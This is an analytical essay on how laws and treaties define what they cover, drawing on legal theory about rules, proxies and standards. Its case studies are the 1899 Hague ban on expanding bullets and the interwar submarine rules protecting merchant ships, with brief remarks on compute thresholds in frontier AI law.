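# Disputed Definitions in Technology Rules: Expanding Bullets, Submarines, Autonomous Weapons and Frontier AI Thresholds

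## How a rule marks out what it covers

Laws and treaties on new technology have to state what they apply to, and the parties often disagree about it. States meeting at The Hague in 1899 banned bullets that expand in the human body. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed on limits to what submarines could do to merchant ships. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human choosing each one. In the 2020s, the European Union and several American states passed laws on "frontier" AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Each effort depended on a term whose scope someone had reason to contest. In 1915, for example, the British owners of a cargo ship with a deck gun still considered it a merchant ship, but a German submarine commander could regard it as a warship.

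A rule's regulated category is the set of things, acts or actors it applies to. Legal theorists used everyday examples, such as a dog in a restaurant and a truck in a park, to work out most of the difficulties of defining such a category.

### Categories and proxies

Rules need categories because a large society cannot run on separate directions to each person. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart started from this point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, and concluded that law has to refer mainly to classes of people, acts and things. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used the same fact to distinguish rules, which always concern a class of events, from commands, which can concern a single event.

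The class serves a purpose, which Schauer calls the rule's background justification. Legislators who set a minimum driving age of sixteen want responsible drivers on the road. A police officer cannot tell by looking whether a driver is responsible, but can check the driver's date of birth. Age is a proxy, an easily observed feature that stands in for the quality the legislators care about. Laws on frontier AI also use a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the advantages of compute that people can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. A rule's threshold is the value at which it begins to apply, such as sixteen years or a given number of operations.

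A rule that relies on a proxy never covers exactly the cases its purpose calls for. A minimum driving age is over-inclusive because it bars a careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it lets a reckless forty-year-old drive. In frontier AI law, Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the only regime meant for them.

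The two errors need different remedies. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. An owner who lets in a guide dog declines to use a power that the rule gives, while an owner who invokes the rule against a pig or a bear claims a power that it does not give. Schauer thinks the second usually needs more justification, though he adds that this depends on how bad one thinks wrongful uses of power are compared with wrongful failures to use it. The difference is probably even larger between states, because a government that agreed to ban one weapon will not readily accept that the ban's purpose extends to another.

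Schauer argues that if officials dropped the proxy and applied the purpose directly, the rule would become a rule of thumb, which people follow when it gives the right result and ignore when it does not. A rule in his sense is "entrenched", meaning that officials treat its wording as a reason to act even in cases where following it does not serve its purpose. He allows for a middle position, in which an official may depart from a rule but has to count the value of having rules among the reasons for following it. Having a rule therefore means accepting some cases where it does not fit its purpose, and a single such case does not show that the drafters made a mistake. The important questions are how many such cases there are and whether people can create them deliberately.

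### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A person has to decide these cases and take responsibility for the decision, because dictionaries and logic do not settle them. Hart later called this property of general language "open texture". He noted that human invention keeps producing new variants of familiar things. Debatable cases therefore arise sooner under rules about technology than under most other rules.

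In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart argued that we should not want to solve this problem with a longer definition, even as an ideal. He gave two connected reasons. Legislators do not know what combinations of facts the future will bring, and so their own aim is unfinished. The people who wrote the park rule had chosen peace and quiet over cars and buses, but they had never chosen between peace and quiet and the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, because the question had not come up. A drafter can still fix the meaning of "vehicle" by listing necessary and sufficient features. This gives certainty, but it means the drafter decides a range of future cases "in the dark", before anyone can see what is at stake in them.

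Hart's Harvard critic Lon Fuller replied with a different kind of case, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller took this to show that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for. Fifty years later Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, pointed out that the example is troubling only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule posed a problem. On this reading, which seems right, the rule's wording is clear and the problem is the result it produces. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a rule against sleeping in a railway station, because one could quibble over whether a truck on a pedestal still counts as a vehicle. The drafters aimed the station rule at people using the station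 as a home, but a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train also breaks it.

The park rule therefore raises more than one kind of difficulty. It is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers a bicycle. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule is over-inclusive in banning it. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it allows a loud brass band, which is clearly not a vehicle but still ruins the quiet. A sharper definition helps only with the bicycle and can make the other problems worse. If the park authority defined a vehicle as anything with an engine of more than fifty cubic centimetres, every gatekeeper could apply the rule without hesitation, but it would no longer keep out electric cars.

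### Precise rules and broad standards

A legislature can also leave the category loose on purpose. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket drivers going faster than fifty-five miles an hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". Lawyers call the first kind of norm a rule and the second a standard. *How to Do Things with Standards* distinguishes the two by their vocabulary, with rules using relatively precise, descriptive terms and standards using evaluative or vague ones that require judgment from whoever applies them.

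*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by when the law gets its content and who bears the cost. A rule gets its content before people act, so the cost falls mostly on the lawmaker, who has to find out in advance where the line should go. A standard is cheap to write because it gets its content afterwards, but the cost passes to the people who must guess what it requires and the judges who must apply it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it demands, which favours rules. He also separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws, since a rule can be crude or very detailed. It would follow that a rule is worth its cost where the same situation recurs many times, and that a standard suits situations that are rare or that nobody yet understands. New technology makes the choice difficult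 because lawmakers initially lack the information a good rule needs, yet a standard may yield its first clear answer only after serious harm.

Hart thought precise rules succeed where one recognisable feature outweighs nearly everything that could accompany it. His example is killing. The circumstances vary enormously, but few of them change our view of the act, so a flat prohibition with a short list of exceptions works. In other areas, he observed, legal systems set a general standard and let someone fill it in later. An agency may specify what counts as a "safe system" of work in each industry, or courts may build up the meaning of reasonable care case by case. Both techniques need an institution with authority to decide. Weapons treaties seldom provide one, which leaves each government to fill in the standard for itself.

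The law of war nonetheless relies on both forms. Its best-known standard for weapons forbids those that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what is needed to put an enemy soldier out of the fight. The law also protects certain persons and ships, including civilians, the wounded and hospital ships, and gives merchant ships a narrower protection against attack without warning. Each protection lasts only while the person or ship keeps the status or behaviour it depends on.

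### Seven kinds of definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sorts the features a lawmaker might use to define a rule's scope into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Describing weapons treaties and the newer AI laws requires a more detailed list. The kinds of feature differ most in who can check whether a rule covers a given case, and when.

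| The definition refers to | Example | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A bullet whose hard jacket does not entirely cover its core | Anyone with a cartridge in hand, before use |
| Effect | A weapon that causes unnecessary suffering | Surgeons and investigators, after harm; laboratory tests give a forecast before use |
| Function | A weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention | The maker before use and the operator during use; outsiders can seldom tell |
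| Status or conduct | A merchant ship that does not resist a search | The commander on the spot, during use |
| Quantity | An AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations | The developer, before use; a regulator, from the developer's records |
| Actor | An AI developer above a $500 million revenue line | An auditor, from the accounts, before use |
| Tested capability | An AI model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon | Testers with access to the model, before use if their tests bring the ability out; otherwise investigators, after harm |

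Criteria that can be checked early tend to be further from the harm a rule is meant to prevent. Construction, quantity and actor are easy to establish in advance, but they are only proxies. A company's revenue, for example, is not dangerous in itself. Effect is the harm itself, but it can be known for certain only after someone has suffered it. Function and capability fall in between. They describe what a device or model can do, which is closer to what worries people, but an outsider may need the maker's cooperation to find out. For example, the same missile launcher may run with or without an operator approving each shot, and an outsider can't tell which from a photograph.

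A law can use two kinds of criteria in sequence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute, which is easy to measure, as a filter to select models for more demanding tests. This makes over-inclusion less burdensome, since a harmless model that passes the threshold may face only an examination. It does little about under-inclusion, because no one examines models below the threshold.

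### Requirements that conflict

Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law. It must not be over-inclusive, because regulation should be proportionate to its aim, and it must not be under-inclusive, or the law will be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, because people are entitled to know their duties. It should be practicable, so that someone can decide a concrete case with little effort from information they would normally have. It should also be flexible, using elements that technical progress will not soon make outdated. Schuett classes the last two as good legislative practice and traces the others to higher law or general legal principles.

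Schuett applies the list to existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" and finds them over-inclusive, under-inclusive and vague. He calls their understandability and practicability debatable. They clearly meet only one requirement, flexibility, because a phrase like "machines that achieve goals" is broad enough to still apply after decades of technical change. Definitions by technical approach, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), are precise and easy to check, but nobody knows whether developers will still use the technique in ten years. Schuett notes that defining the approach more broadly makes the definition more flexible but less precise.

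Covering every dangerous system also conflicts with leaving out harmless ones. A lawmaker who worries about missing dangerous systems can list more techniques, but each addition brings in harmless systems. Schuett prefers to combine elements, as in a law on facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and rely on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples. This reduces over-inclusion, but each added condition gives suppliers another way to avoid the law. A supplier who trains the same product by another method, for example, is no longer covered.

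*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) takes practicability further, asking that each element of a definition correspond to a feature that authorities can observe or find in documents, so that they can verify compliance objectively. That is sound advice for enforcement, but it pushes drafters towards proxies. Schuett rates definitions by capability favourably, but his ratings depend on simple examples, such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, which he treats as a yes-or-no matter. "Substantial help" with a weapon is a matter of degree, and competent testers could disagree about it.

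One objection is that courts have always coped with vague words. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees, and that leaving a word to a court changes only who has to solve the problem. The second reply may dismiss the objection too quickly for a domestic statute, since the court does then solve the problem. It is stronger for a treaty that has no court to interpret it.

### Four ways a rule can fail

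People use "failed rule" to describe several different outcomes. The parties may never reach agreement; the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ran for a decade without producing a treaty. They may agree on a text that binds nobody, such as the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies gave the Biden administration, or on a treaty that the most important state declines to join. They may accept a binding rule and then break it, as states did with the submarine rules in the Second World War. Or everyone may obey the rule while the harm continues, because the definition leaves out some of what causes it. For example, an army could issue a bullet with an intact jacket that wounds as badly as the ones the ban describes.

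The wording is plainly at fault only in the last of these. When talks collapse over a definition, the word may be the real obstacle, or a government that never wanted limits may be using it as an excuse. Breaches are similarly ambiguous. A navy that sinks a merchant ship can argue that the ship had lost its protection, which is a dispute about the category, or it may have decided that obeying the rule was too great a disadvantage.

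## Expanding bullet: a ban written around how a bullet is made

Within a few years of the 1899 Hague Declaration on expanding bullets, armies were firing fully jacketed bullets that could wound just as badly. The states that joined the Declaration agreed not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". The Declaration gives two examples, both described by how the bullet is made: one whose hard envelope leaves part of the core bare, and one whose envelope has incisions in it. The envelope, now usually called the jacket, is a thin layer of hard metal around a lead core.

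The words "such as" can be read in two ways. On an effect reading, the test is whether the bullet expands or flattens easily, and the examples only illustrate designs that usually do. On a construction reading, the parties already decided that any bullet with an incomplete or cut jacket counts as an expanding bullet, so an inspector only has to look at the cartridge. A bullet that has a gap in its jacket but keeps its shape in the body is therefore lawful only on the effect reading. The American armed forces later adopted such a bullet.

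Both readings concern the bullet rather than the wound. The delegates used expansion as a proxy for injuries worse than war requires. The preamble makes this purpose fairly clear by invoking the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive projectiles because such weapons needlessly worsen the suffering of men already out of the fight. The 1899 ban bound its parties only in wars with each other, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting.

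### The bullet from Dum Dum

For most of the nineteenth century armies fired plain lead bullets, which expanded in flesh, so a ban on expansion would have covered nearly every rifle in Europe. Jacketed bullets arrived with the small-bore rifle because soft lead clogged its tightly twisted rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a bullet. A British declaration of 1899 denied that humanitarian motives had anything to do with the change. Holls (1900), a member of the American delegation, reprinted it in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*.

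British troops used a jacketed .303-inch bullet in the Chitral campaign on India's north-west frontier in 1895. According to the British declaration, the bullet drilled through bone without fracturing it, and some of the men it hit went on fighting. The British government ordered experiments and chose the less destructive of two recommended designs, the Mark IV, which had a small cavity in its head. The Indian government adopted a bullet with a little of the lead tip exposed, made at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta. People soon used "dum-dum" for both designs.

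A bullet's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its velocity (E = ½mv²), but the energy it still carries when it leaves the body does no damage there. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, explains that an expanding bullet's surface grows rapidly on impact, which greatly increases the energy it transfers. Longuet (2017), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, puts the transfer at 20% for the early jacketed .303 and about 80% for the dum-dum. The modified bullet left the barrel with 3,136 joules, so at close range those shares would mean roughly 630 joules for the jacketed bullet and 2,500 for the dum-dum. The extra energy throws tissue violently aside.

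At The Hague, the Swiss delegation asked whether to prohibit projectiles that aggravate wounds, and the Dutch strongly supported the idea. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, answered that jacketed bullets did not protect British soldiers against determined enemies. He also said that the English public would never accept a bullet that caused useless suffering. Chas (2026) reports in *Against the laws of humanity* that Ardagh caused general consternation by defending the use of expanding bullets against "savage races". Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, called such ideas contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

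The medical evidence came from Paul von Bruns, a professor at Tübingen who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and described the damage. His report led a prominent surgeon, Friedrich von Esmarch, to appeal to the conference for a ban. But the British surgeon Alexander Ogston pointed out that Bruns had tested soft-nosed Mauser bullets made in Germany, not the British bullet. Critics compared the Mauser bullets to the "half-naked" ammunition of big-game hunters. Ardagh made the same complaint to the delegates. The Russian delegate Gilinsky replied that the two bullets were similar and that two wars had shown the cruelty of the British one. In Holls's record, nobody at the conference produced test results for the Dum-Dum itself.

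### Crozier's alternative

Captain William Crozier, an American ordnance officer, wanted the rule to state its purpose. His amendment would have forbidden any bullet that inflicts wounds of useless cruelty, much like the law of war's general standard against unnecessary suffering. He told the full conference that any army wanting more shock from a small bullet would study the prohibition and find that other designs were still allowed. In one of the examples Holls gives from him, a designer could cover the core completely but make much of the jacket too thin to have any effect. A bullet's point could also turn aside on entering the body, so that the bullet travelled end over end, or its shape could tear flesh without deforming. Crozier thought some of these would be crueller than a bullet that grew wider in a regular way, in which case the ban would have made wounds worse.

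Critics in the committee said Crozier's wording was too vague and would leave little of the ban. Crozier replied that his text was stricter because it covered every cruel design, and that it would ban the Dum-Dum if anyone could prove the case against it. He was right about the loopholes, as the next fifteen years showed, but his critics had reason to worry about vagueness. Ardagh had already told the Dutch delegate van Karnebeek that Britain could accept Crozier's text, while the British declaration described the Mark IV as having the minimum stopping effect necessary. Britain could probably have signed Crozier's rule and kept its bullet, because no court or inspector had the authority to overrule Britain's own view of the bullet.

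The committee approved the construction-based text by twenty votes to two, with Portugal abstaining, and never voted on the amendment. In the plenary session on 21 July 1899, the delegates decided by seventeen votes to eight not to vote on Crozier's text first. They then adopted the Declaration by twenty-two to two, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal again abstaining.

Britain changed its position eight years later and acceded in a notice dated 30 August 1907 (UK Treaty Series, 1907). By then, according to Chas, it had dropped all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Its military delegates had recommended signing only if everyone else did, because they feared facing an enemy with better "stopping" ammunition. The United States never joined.

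### Race and empire

Expanding bullets were singled out for a ban even though artillery shells and machine guns were also becoming deadlier. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth (2022), in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, argue that the ban was largely the product of a media spectacle about the wounds that British troops inflicted in colonial wars. Chas also points to the interests of other governments. Few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so most states could support a ban without giving up much. The bullet had also become a symbol of British power. Russia, which had called the conference, was struggling to pay for new artillery and did not want another advanced weapon to match.

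Many opponents of the bullet also believed that the law protected only Europeans. In his appeal, Esmarch allowed that such missiles were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" but regretted that they might be used in European wars. Hamilton and Barker, two British writers on the other side of the debate, attacked this as inconsistent, arguing that if a dum-dum was permissible against black men, it could not be wrong against white ones. The Declaration's terms fitted Esmarch's view, because a colonised people could not become a party to it and so had no protection under it.

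Holls's account suggests that Britain had more reason to vote against the ban than keeping the bullet for its colonies. Van Karnebeek suggested attaching the ban to the St Petersburg agreement, and pointed out to the British delegates that it would then bind only the member states and leave them free to use the bullet in colonial wars. Lord Pauncefote, who led the delegation, still declined. He objected that the text condemned a bullet that British experts did not consider needlessly cruel, and that its technical details might prove embarrassing later. Britain had adopted the Mark IV for its own army, and issuing a separate bullet for each kind of enemy would have been awkward. It seems to have wanted to be free to use such bullets against European armies as well.

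### Jacketed bullets that tumble or break up

The hard case Crozier had predicted arose almost at once. France adopted a pointed bullet in 1899, Germany in 1905, Russia in 1908 and Britain in 1911, according to Paul Cornish's *Expanding Bullets* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Designers wanted better flight, but a pointed bullet has its centre of gravity towards the rear and flies point-first only because the rifling makes it spin. In the body it loses that stability and often turns over, causing damage that Cornish judges arguably worse than a dum-dum's. *Over a century of service*, a history of the .303 round, says that Britain's pointed bullet had a two-part core, which put still more of its weight at the back.

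A tumbling bullet with an intact jacket is lawful on both readings of the Declaration, since its jacket has no gap and the bullet need not flatten. The ban is therefore under-inclusive on either reading. Armies arrived at such bullets while seeking greater range and accuracy, so they didn't have to plan to evade the ban.

During the First World War, several armies ran short of modern rifles and issued old ones that fired plain, unjacketed lead bullets. The Turks, Russians and Italians used these bullets, as did the Germans in Africa. They expanded in the body, so if the ban is read in terms of effect, they should be the clearest examples of what the parties had agreed not to use. Yet Cornish reports that people accepted them as lawful. By contrast, the British army hastily withdrew a flat-nosed revolver bullet from the front after a German complaint, while other unjacketed revolver cartridges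 stayed in service.

Both sides accused each other of firing dum-dums, usually on weak evidence. Few people in 1914 knew that pointed bullets tumbled, so doctors and journalists often took a terrible wound as proof of an illegal bullet. In *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, a summary of her history of the dum-dum, Abbenhuis (2026) describes how the name became a way to denounce an enemy. A German postcard of about 1916 accused the French of using "infamous" dum-dums. She also notes that expanding bullets became common among hunters and police after the ban.

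Some jacketed bullets also break apart. In 1989 Martin Fackler, an American army surgeon and wound researcher, published photographs comparing two versions of the same NATO rifle cartridge. The American bullet stayed whole in soft tissue, while the German one turned quickly and fragmented. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed new weapons for decades as an American government lawyer, writes in a *Small Arms Defense Journal* article on the Declaration that Germany's 1992 manual on the law of war went beyond the 1899 wording by also prohibiting projectiles that deform or tumble early in the body. Parks recalls telling the manual's author that German ammunition did this, and the author admitted not having known or asked.

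### A hollow tip made for accuracy

The two readings of the Declaration give different answers for the MatchKing, a target-shooting bullet that the American firm Sierra introduced in the 1950s. Sierra forms the jacket from the back and inserts the lead through the front, which makes the bullets more consistent than the usual method does but leaves a hole in the tip less than 0.03 inches (about 0.8 millimetres) across. Sierra advises against hunting with the MatchKing because it did not consider what happens after impact when designing it. But the jacket does not entirely cover the core, and the Declaration gives this kind of jacket as an example of what it bans.

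Parks reviewed the bullet in September 1980, when army marksmen asked whether they could use it in competitions. He approved it within a week and called it "open tip" instead of "hollow point", which people associated with the ban. A 1985 army opinion declared it lawful for snipers to use in combat. In *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition*, Parks (2012) says the test is what a bullet is intended to do and how it behaves in the body, whatever it looks like. This test adds the designer's intention to the effect reading.

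Fackler supplied evidence for it in 1985. He fired the bullet into chilled gelatin that he had calibrated to stretch and crush like living tissue. The bullet behaved much like the standard fully jacketed one, and he even suggested enlarging the hole to improve its effect, but the army did not. The military case for the bullet rested on accuracy. In army tests it was 36% more accurate at 300 metres than the ammunition it replaced. Parks argues in an earlier article in the *Small Arms Defense Journal* that a more accurate sniper also puts fewer civilians at risk.

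Parks's conclusion about the MatchKing seems right if the ban is about wounds. His general account of the rule is more doubtful. He writes as though the ban covered only bullets that expand easily "at all distances". The Declaration contains no such condition, and adding it would allow a bullet that expands only at close range. The lawyers who approved the ammunition also worked for the government that wanted it, though Parks reports that Swiss and Dutch experts agreed.

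Testing by effect also has a practical weakness. A good result in gelatin applies only to bullets built like the sample, so even a reviewer who cares only about effects has to check construction. In a 2003 case, Army lawyers approved a new 6.8-millimetre cartridge after tests at an FBI laboratory. They then asked the laboratory to cut open some bullets from the production line, and the technicians found a deep cavity that the test samples had lacked. The lawyers withdrew their approval, and since then the legal review has included cutting open every proposed bullet.

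### Police bullets

Police forces in New York, Switzerland and France, among many others, use expanding bullets. They usually argue that these bullets are more likely to stop an armed suspect at once and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Campaigners have objected that governments are shooting their own citizens with ammunition considered too inhumane for war.

Longuet defends the difference, mainly by comparing the bullets' energies. The bullet from a common police pistol cartridge leaves the barrel with 490 joules, less than a sixth of the energy of the modified .303, so it cannot do the same damage even if it flattens completely. In Longuet's view, police bullets violate the Declaration's wording but not its purpose, so the wording is over-inclusive.

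The comparison does not help with rifles. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper killed a barricaded gunman with an expanding bullet from a military rifle. Longuet justifies such use by the rules on when police may shoot. Police may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, whereas soldiers may attack enemy combatants who threaten nobody at that moment. Longuet would therefore permit expanding bullets in a planned hostage rescue during a war if the rescuers followed the police rules on force. Under this approach, a bullet's lawfulness depends on the operation, so inspecting the cartridge is not enough to determine it.

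### Counting joules

A treaty concerned with wounds could measure the energy that causes them. Longuet quotes figures from *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (2003), by the Red Cross specialists Coupland and Loye. A late nineteenth-century rifle delivers up to about 3,000 joules and a police handgun about 500. If surgery is available, about 12% of people with a 500-joule abdominal wound die, compared with more than 50%, and possibly nearer 90%, of those with a 3,000-joule wound. In a separate study of Red Cross surgical records, where patients typically waited hours for treatment, Coupland found that mortality from abdominal wounds stayed below 20% when the bullet transferred less than 1,100 joules. It reached 60% at 1,400 joules and 80% at 1,500.

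Switzerland turned this approach into a draft rule at the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states later discussed autonomous weapons. The rule would have prohibited bullets that transfer more than 20 joules per centimetre to human tissue during the first 15 centimetres of their path, when fired from 25 metres or more. A bullet at the limit would release 300 joules over those 15 centimetres, about a tenth of the energy a standard NATO rifle bullet carries when it leaves the barrel.

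A definition like this would cover a bullet that tumbles or breaks up early, and it would not ban a bullet for a harmless hole in its tip. Laboratories could apply it before an army bought the ammunition. It would still be a proxy for injury, because the damage depends on which organ the bullet strikes and whether it hits bone, and gelatin contains neither organs nor bone. A designer could also make a bullet that stays stable for 15 centimetres and tumbles just beyond that depth.

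States did not adopt the Swiss text. Parks writes that governments have known for decades that jacketed rifle bullets sometimes fragment at distances up to 250 metres, and have declined to extend the ban to them. A limit on energy would have required every army to test its existing ammunition, and some of it might well have failed. That was probably a bigger obstacle than any doubt about the measurements. Longuet defends the present law, but thinks a ban based directly on effects would be best if states were writing a new one.

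### What the law is now

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the ban as Rule 77 in its study of customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the ICRC's view, the ban covers every state and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The British, Canadian and Australian military manuals all condemn expanding bullets, but for different reasons. According to Chas, the British and Australian manuals refer to unnecessary injury or suffering, while the Canadian manual calls the bullets indiscriminate.

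The United States rejects the customary rule. Its Law of War Manual says expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", and a Defense Department review in 2013 confirmed that position. The manual cites Crozier's complaint that the conference condemned the Dum-Dum without evidence, and treats police use as a sign that governments do not find such bullets inherently inhumane. This last argument is weak if Longuet is right about energy, because the effects of a pistol bullet are then a poor guide to those of a rifle bullet of the same design. Longuet accepts that some expanding bullets cause no superfluous injury but denies that this disproves the customary rule.

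Parks also observes that the parties promised to "abstain" from the bullets, and infers that they made a reciprocal arms-control bargain without judging the bullets needlessly cruel. This reading fits the clause limiting the ban to wars between parties, but is hard to reconcile with the preamble's appeal to the St Petersburg principles. He also writes, incorrectly, that no later treaty repeated the 1899 wording. The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, repeats it almost word for word in its list of war crimes in international conflicts.

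In 2010 the court's member states extended that crime to civil wars. Their resolution added that a person commits the crime only by using the bullets to "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect" on the target. This condition protects a police officer, or a soldier in a hostage rescue, who chose an expanding bullet to spare bystanders. It also makes the crime much harder to prove, because a prosecutor has to establish why someone fired the bullet as well as what type it was.

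Parks takes the 2010 text as proof that other states had accepted Crozier's argument, and the American manual similarly reads the Rome Statute as creating no ban on expanding bullets as such. It is at least as plausible that the text reflects criminal law, which often requires a guilty purpose before a court may imprison someone, even where the underlying rule does not mention purpose. A government could therefore breach the ban by issuing the bullets even if none of its soldiers committed the crime.

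### Whether the ban has worked

Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation in more than a century, and they say the treaty could therefore be regarded as effective. They add that following its strict wording does not always prevent the very large wounds it was meant to eliminate. Because a dum-dum and a tumbling bullet can both cause a large wound, an accuser would need the cartridge itself to prove a violation, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears. Parks names one exception to general compliance, the German High Command's decision in the Second World War to let snipers on the Eastern Front fire aerial spotting ammunition at people. Those bullets were explosive, though, so they fall under the 1868 declaration.

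Armies may also have obeyed the ban because they gave up little by doing so. In his article on the Declaration, Parks attributes compliance mainly to practical reasons: jacketed bullets feed more reliably through machine guns, armies saw no military need for anything else, and supply officers wanted as few types of ammunition as possible. But Britain, at least, believed in 1899 that it was being asked to give up something important, and it eventually gave it up. The comparison with other weapons considers whether low military value explains the ban's survival.

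Convenience does not easily explain the American experience with the MatchKing. The United States had not joined the Declaration, and its lawyers had approved the bullet for combat in 1985. In 1988 the Navy, apparently unaware of this, bought 280,000 MatchKing bullets with closed tips, hoping this would make them lawful. The Army did not request the open-tipped version for combat until October 1990, and received approval the same day. As late as 2006, a contractor in Iraq refused to issue open-tip ammunition to an Army sniper because the box still carried an old "not for combat use" label, and a military lawyer at first agreed. For years, the ban's description of a jacket kept American soldiers from using a bullet that wounds no worse than the standard one.

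## Merchant ship: the protected category in the submarine rules

Unlike the 1899 ban, which described a weapon, the rules that naval powers wrote for submarines in 1922, 1930 and 1936 described a target. Delegates disagreed about which ships a submarine could sink without warning, not about which vessels were submarines. A submarine could torpedo a warship on sight but had to stop and search a merchant ship, meaning a vessel in private or commercial use. A merchant ship kept this protection only while it behaved like one, so its status could change during a voyage, and a submarine commander looking through a periscope was usually the first to judge whether it had.

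The category mattered most to Britain, which depended on imported food. German submarines sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships in the First World War, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), and 1,198 people died when one of them torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. Weaker naval powers valued the submarine because it could attack the trade of a country whose surface fleet they could not beat, and Britain feared it for much the same reason.

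### How a submarine stops a ship

Navies developed visit and search for surface warships, which normally aimed to capture merchant ships rather than sink them. A cruiser signalled the ship to stop. If the ship kept going, the cruiser fired a blank charge and then a shot across its bow. An officer went aboard to read the ship's papers and inspect the cargo. The cruiser could capture an enemy merchant ship whatever its cargo, but a neutral one only if it was carrying contraband (goods useful to the enemy's war effort), running a blockade or otherwise serving the enemy. The captor then put a prize crew of its own sailors aboard and sent the ship to port, where a court decided whether the capture was lawful. The captor could sink the ship only as a last resort, after bringing the people on board and the ship's papers to safety.

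According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in the 1930s, each of these steps put a submarine at risk. Its torpedoes had a short range, and on the surface it was usually too slow to get into position against a ship that had already seen it. It therefore had to wait underwater ahead of the ship and surface close by, where the ship could ram it, fire at it or give away the submarine's position. A single hole in its thin hull could keep it from diving, its only means of escape. During a search it had to stay on the surface with some of its crew aboard the other vessel.

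Dealing with the ship afterwards was no easier, because a submarine had few sailors to spare for a prize crew and no room for the merchant crew if it sank the ship. In *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, a comment from the Second World War, the American lawyer George Grafton Wilson argued that passengers and crew were entitled to be as safe as they had been before the sinking. He doubted that a submarine met this standard, and thought that lifeboats did so only in exceptional circumstances. On that view, a submarine alone in mid-ocean could hardly ever sink a merchant ship lawfully. The Naval Institute article concluded that a law-abiding submarine commander had no reason to surface, so a merchant captain who saw a submarine come up in his path should assume that its commander meant to break the law.

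Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, similarly agreed with Germany at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 that submarines could not follow the ordinary rules when attacking merchant ships. But he concluded that such attacks had to end, not that the rules had lapsed. If he was right, a duty of visit and search amounted to a ban on submarine attacks against trade. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute, written while the Washington treaty awaited ratification, rejected Root's concession. It argued that a submarine could sometimes stop merchant ships both lawfully and effectively, and that it had to let them go when it could not.

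### The Washington treaty of 1922

Britain asked the conference to abolish submarines. France, Italy and Japan refused, and an advisory committee to the American delegation also wanted to keep them, as long as they obeyed the same rules as surface ships. Root then drafted resolutions on how navies could use submarines, which became the *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922). Arthur Balfour, a British delegate, openly called the resolutions a second line of defence after Britain failed to get submarines abolished.

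Under Article 1, a warship had to order a merchant vessel to submit to visit and search before seizing it. The warship could attack only if the vessel refused after a warning or disobeyed directions after seizure. It could not destroy the vessel without first placing the crew and passengers in safety. A submarine that could not meet these conditions had to let the vessel go. Article 3 made anyone who broke these rules, even under orders, liable to trial "as if for an act of piracy" in any country that caught them. In Article 4, the five signatories declared it practically impossible to use submarines as "commerce destroyers" without breaking the law, and accepted a ban on that use as binding among themselves.

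Articles 1 and 4 seem to conflict, since the first sets out how a submarine may stop a merchant ship and the second apparently forbids it. Carlo Schanzer, the head of the Italian delegation, asked Root how they fitted together. Root replied that they were bound to be inconsistent, because the first stated existing law and the second proposed to change it. He had expected the change to wait until other countries accepted it. Balfour asked why the five powers should not bind themselves at once. The delegates agreed, and both articles went into the treaty as current obligations.

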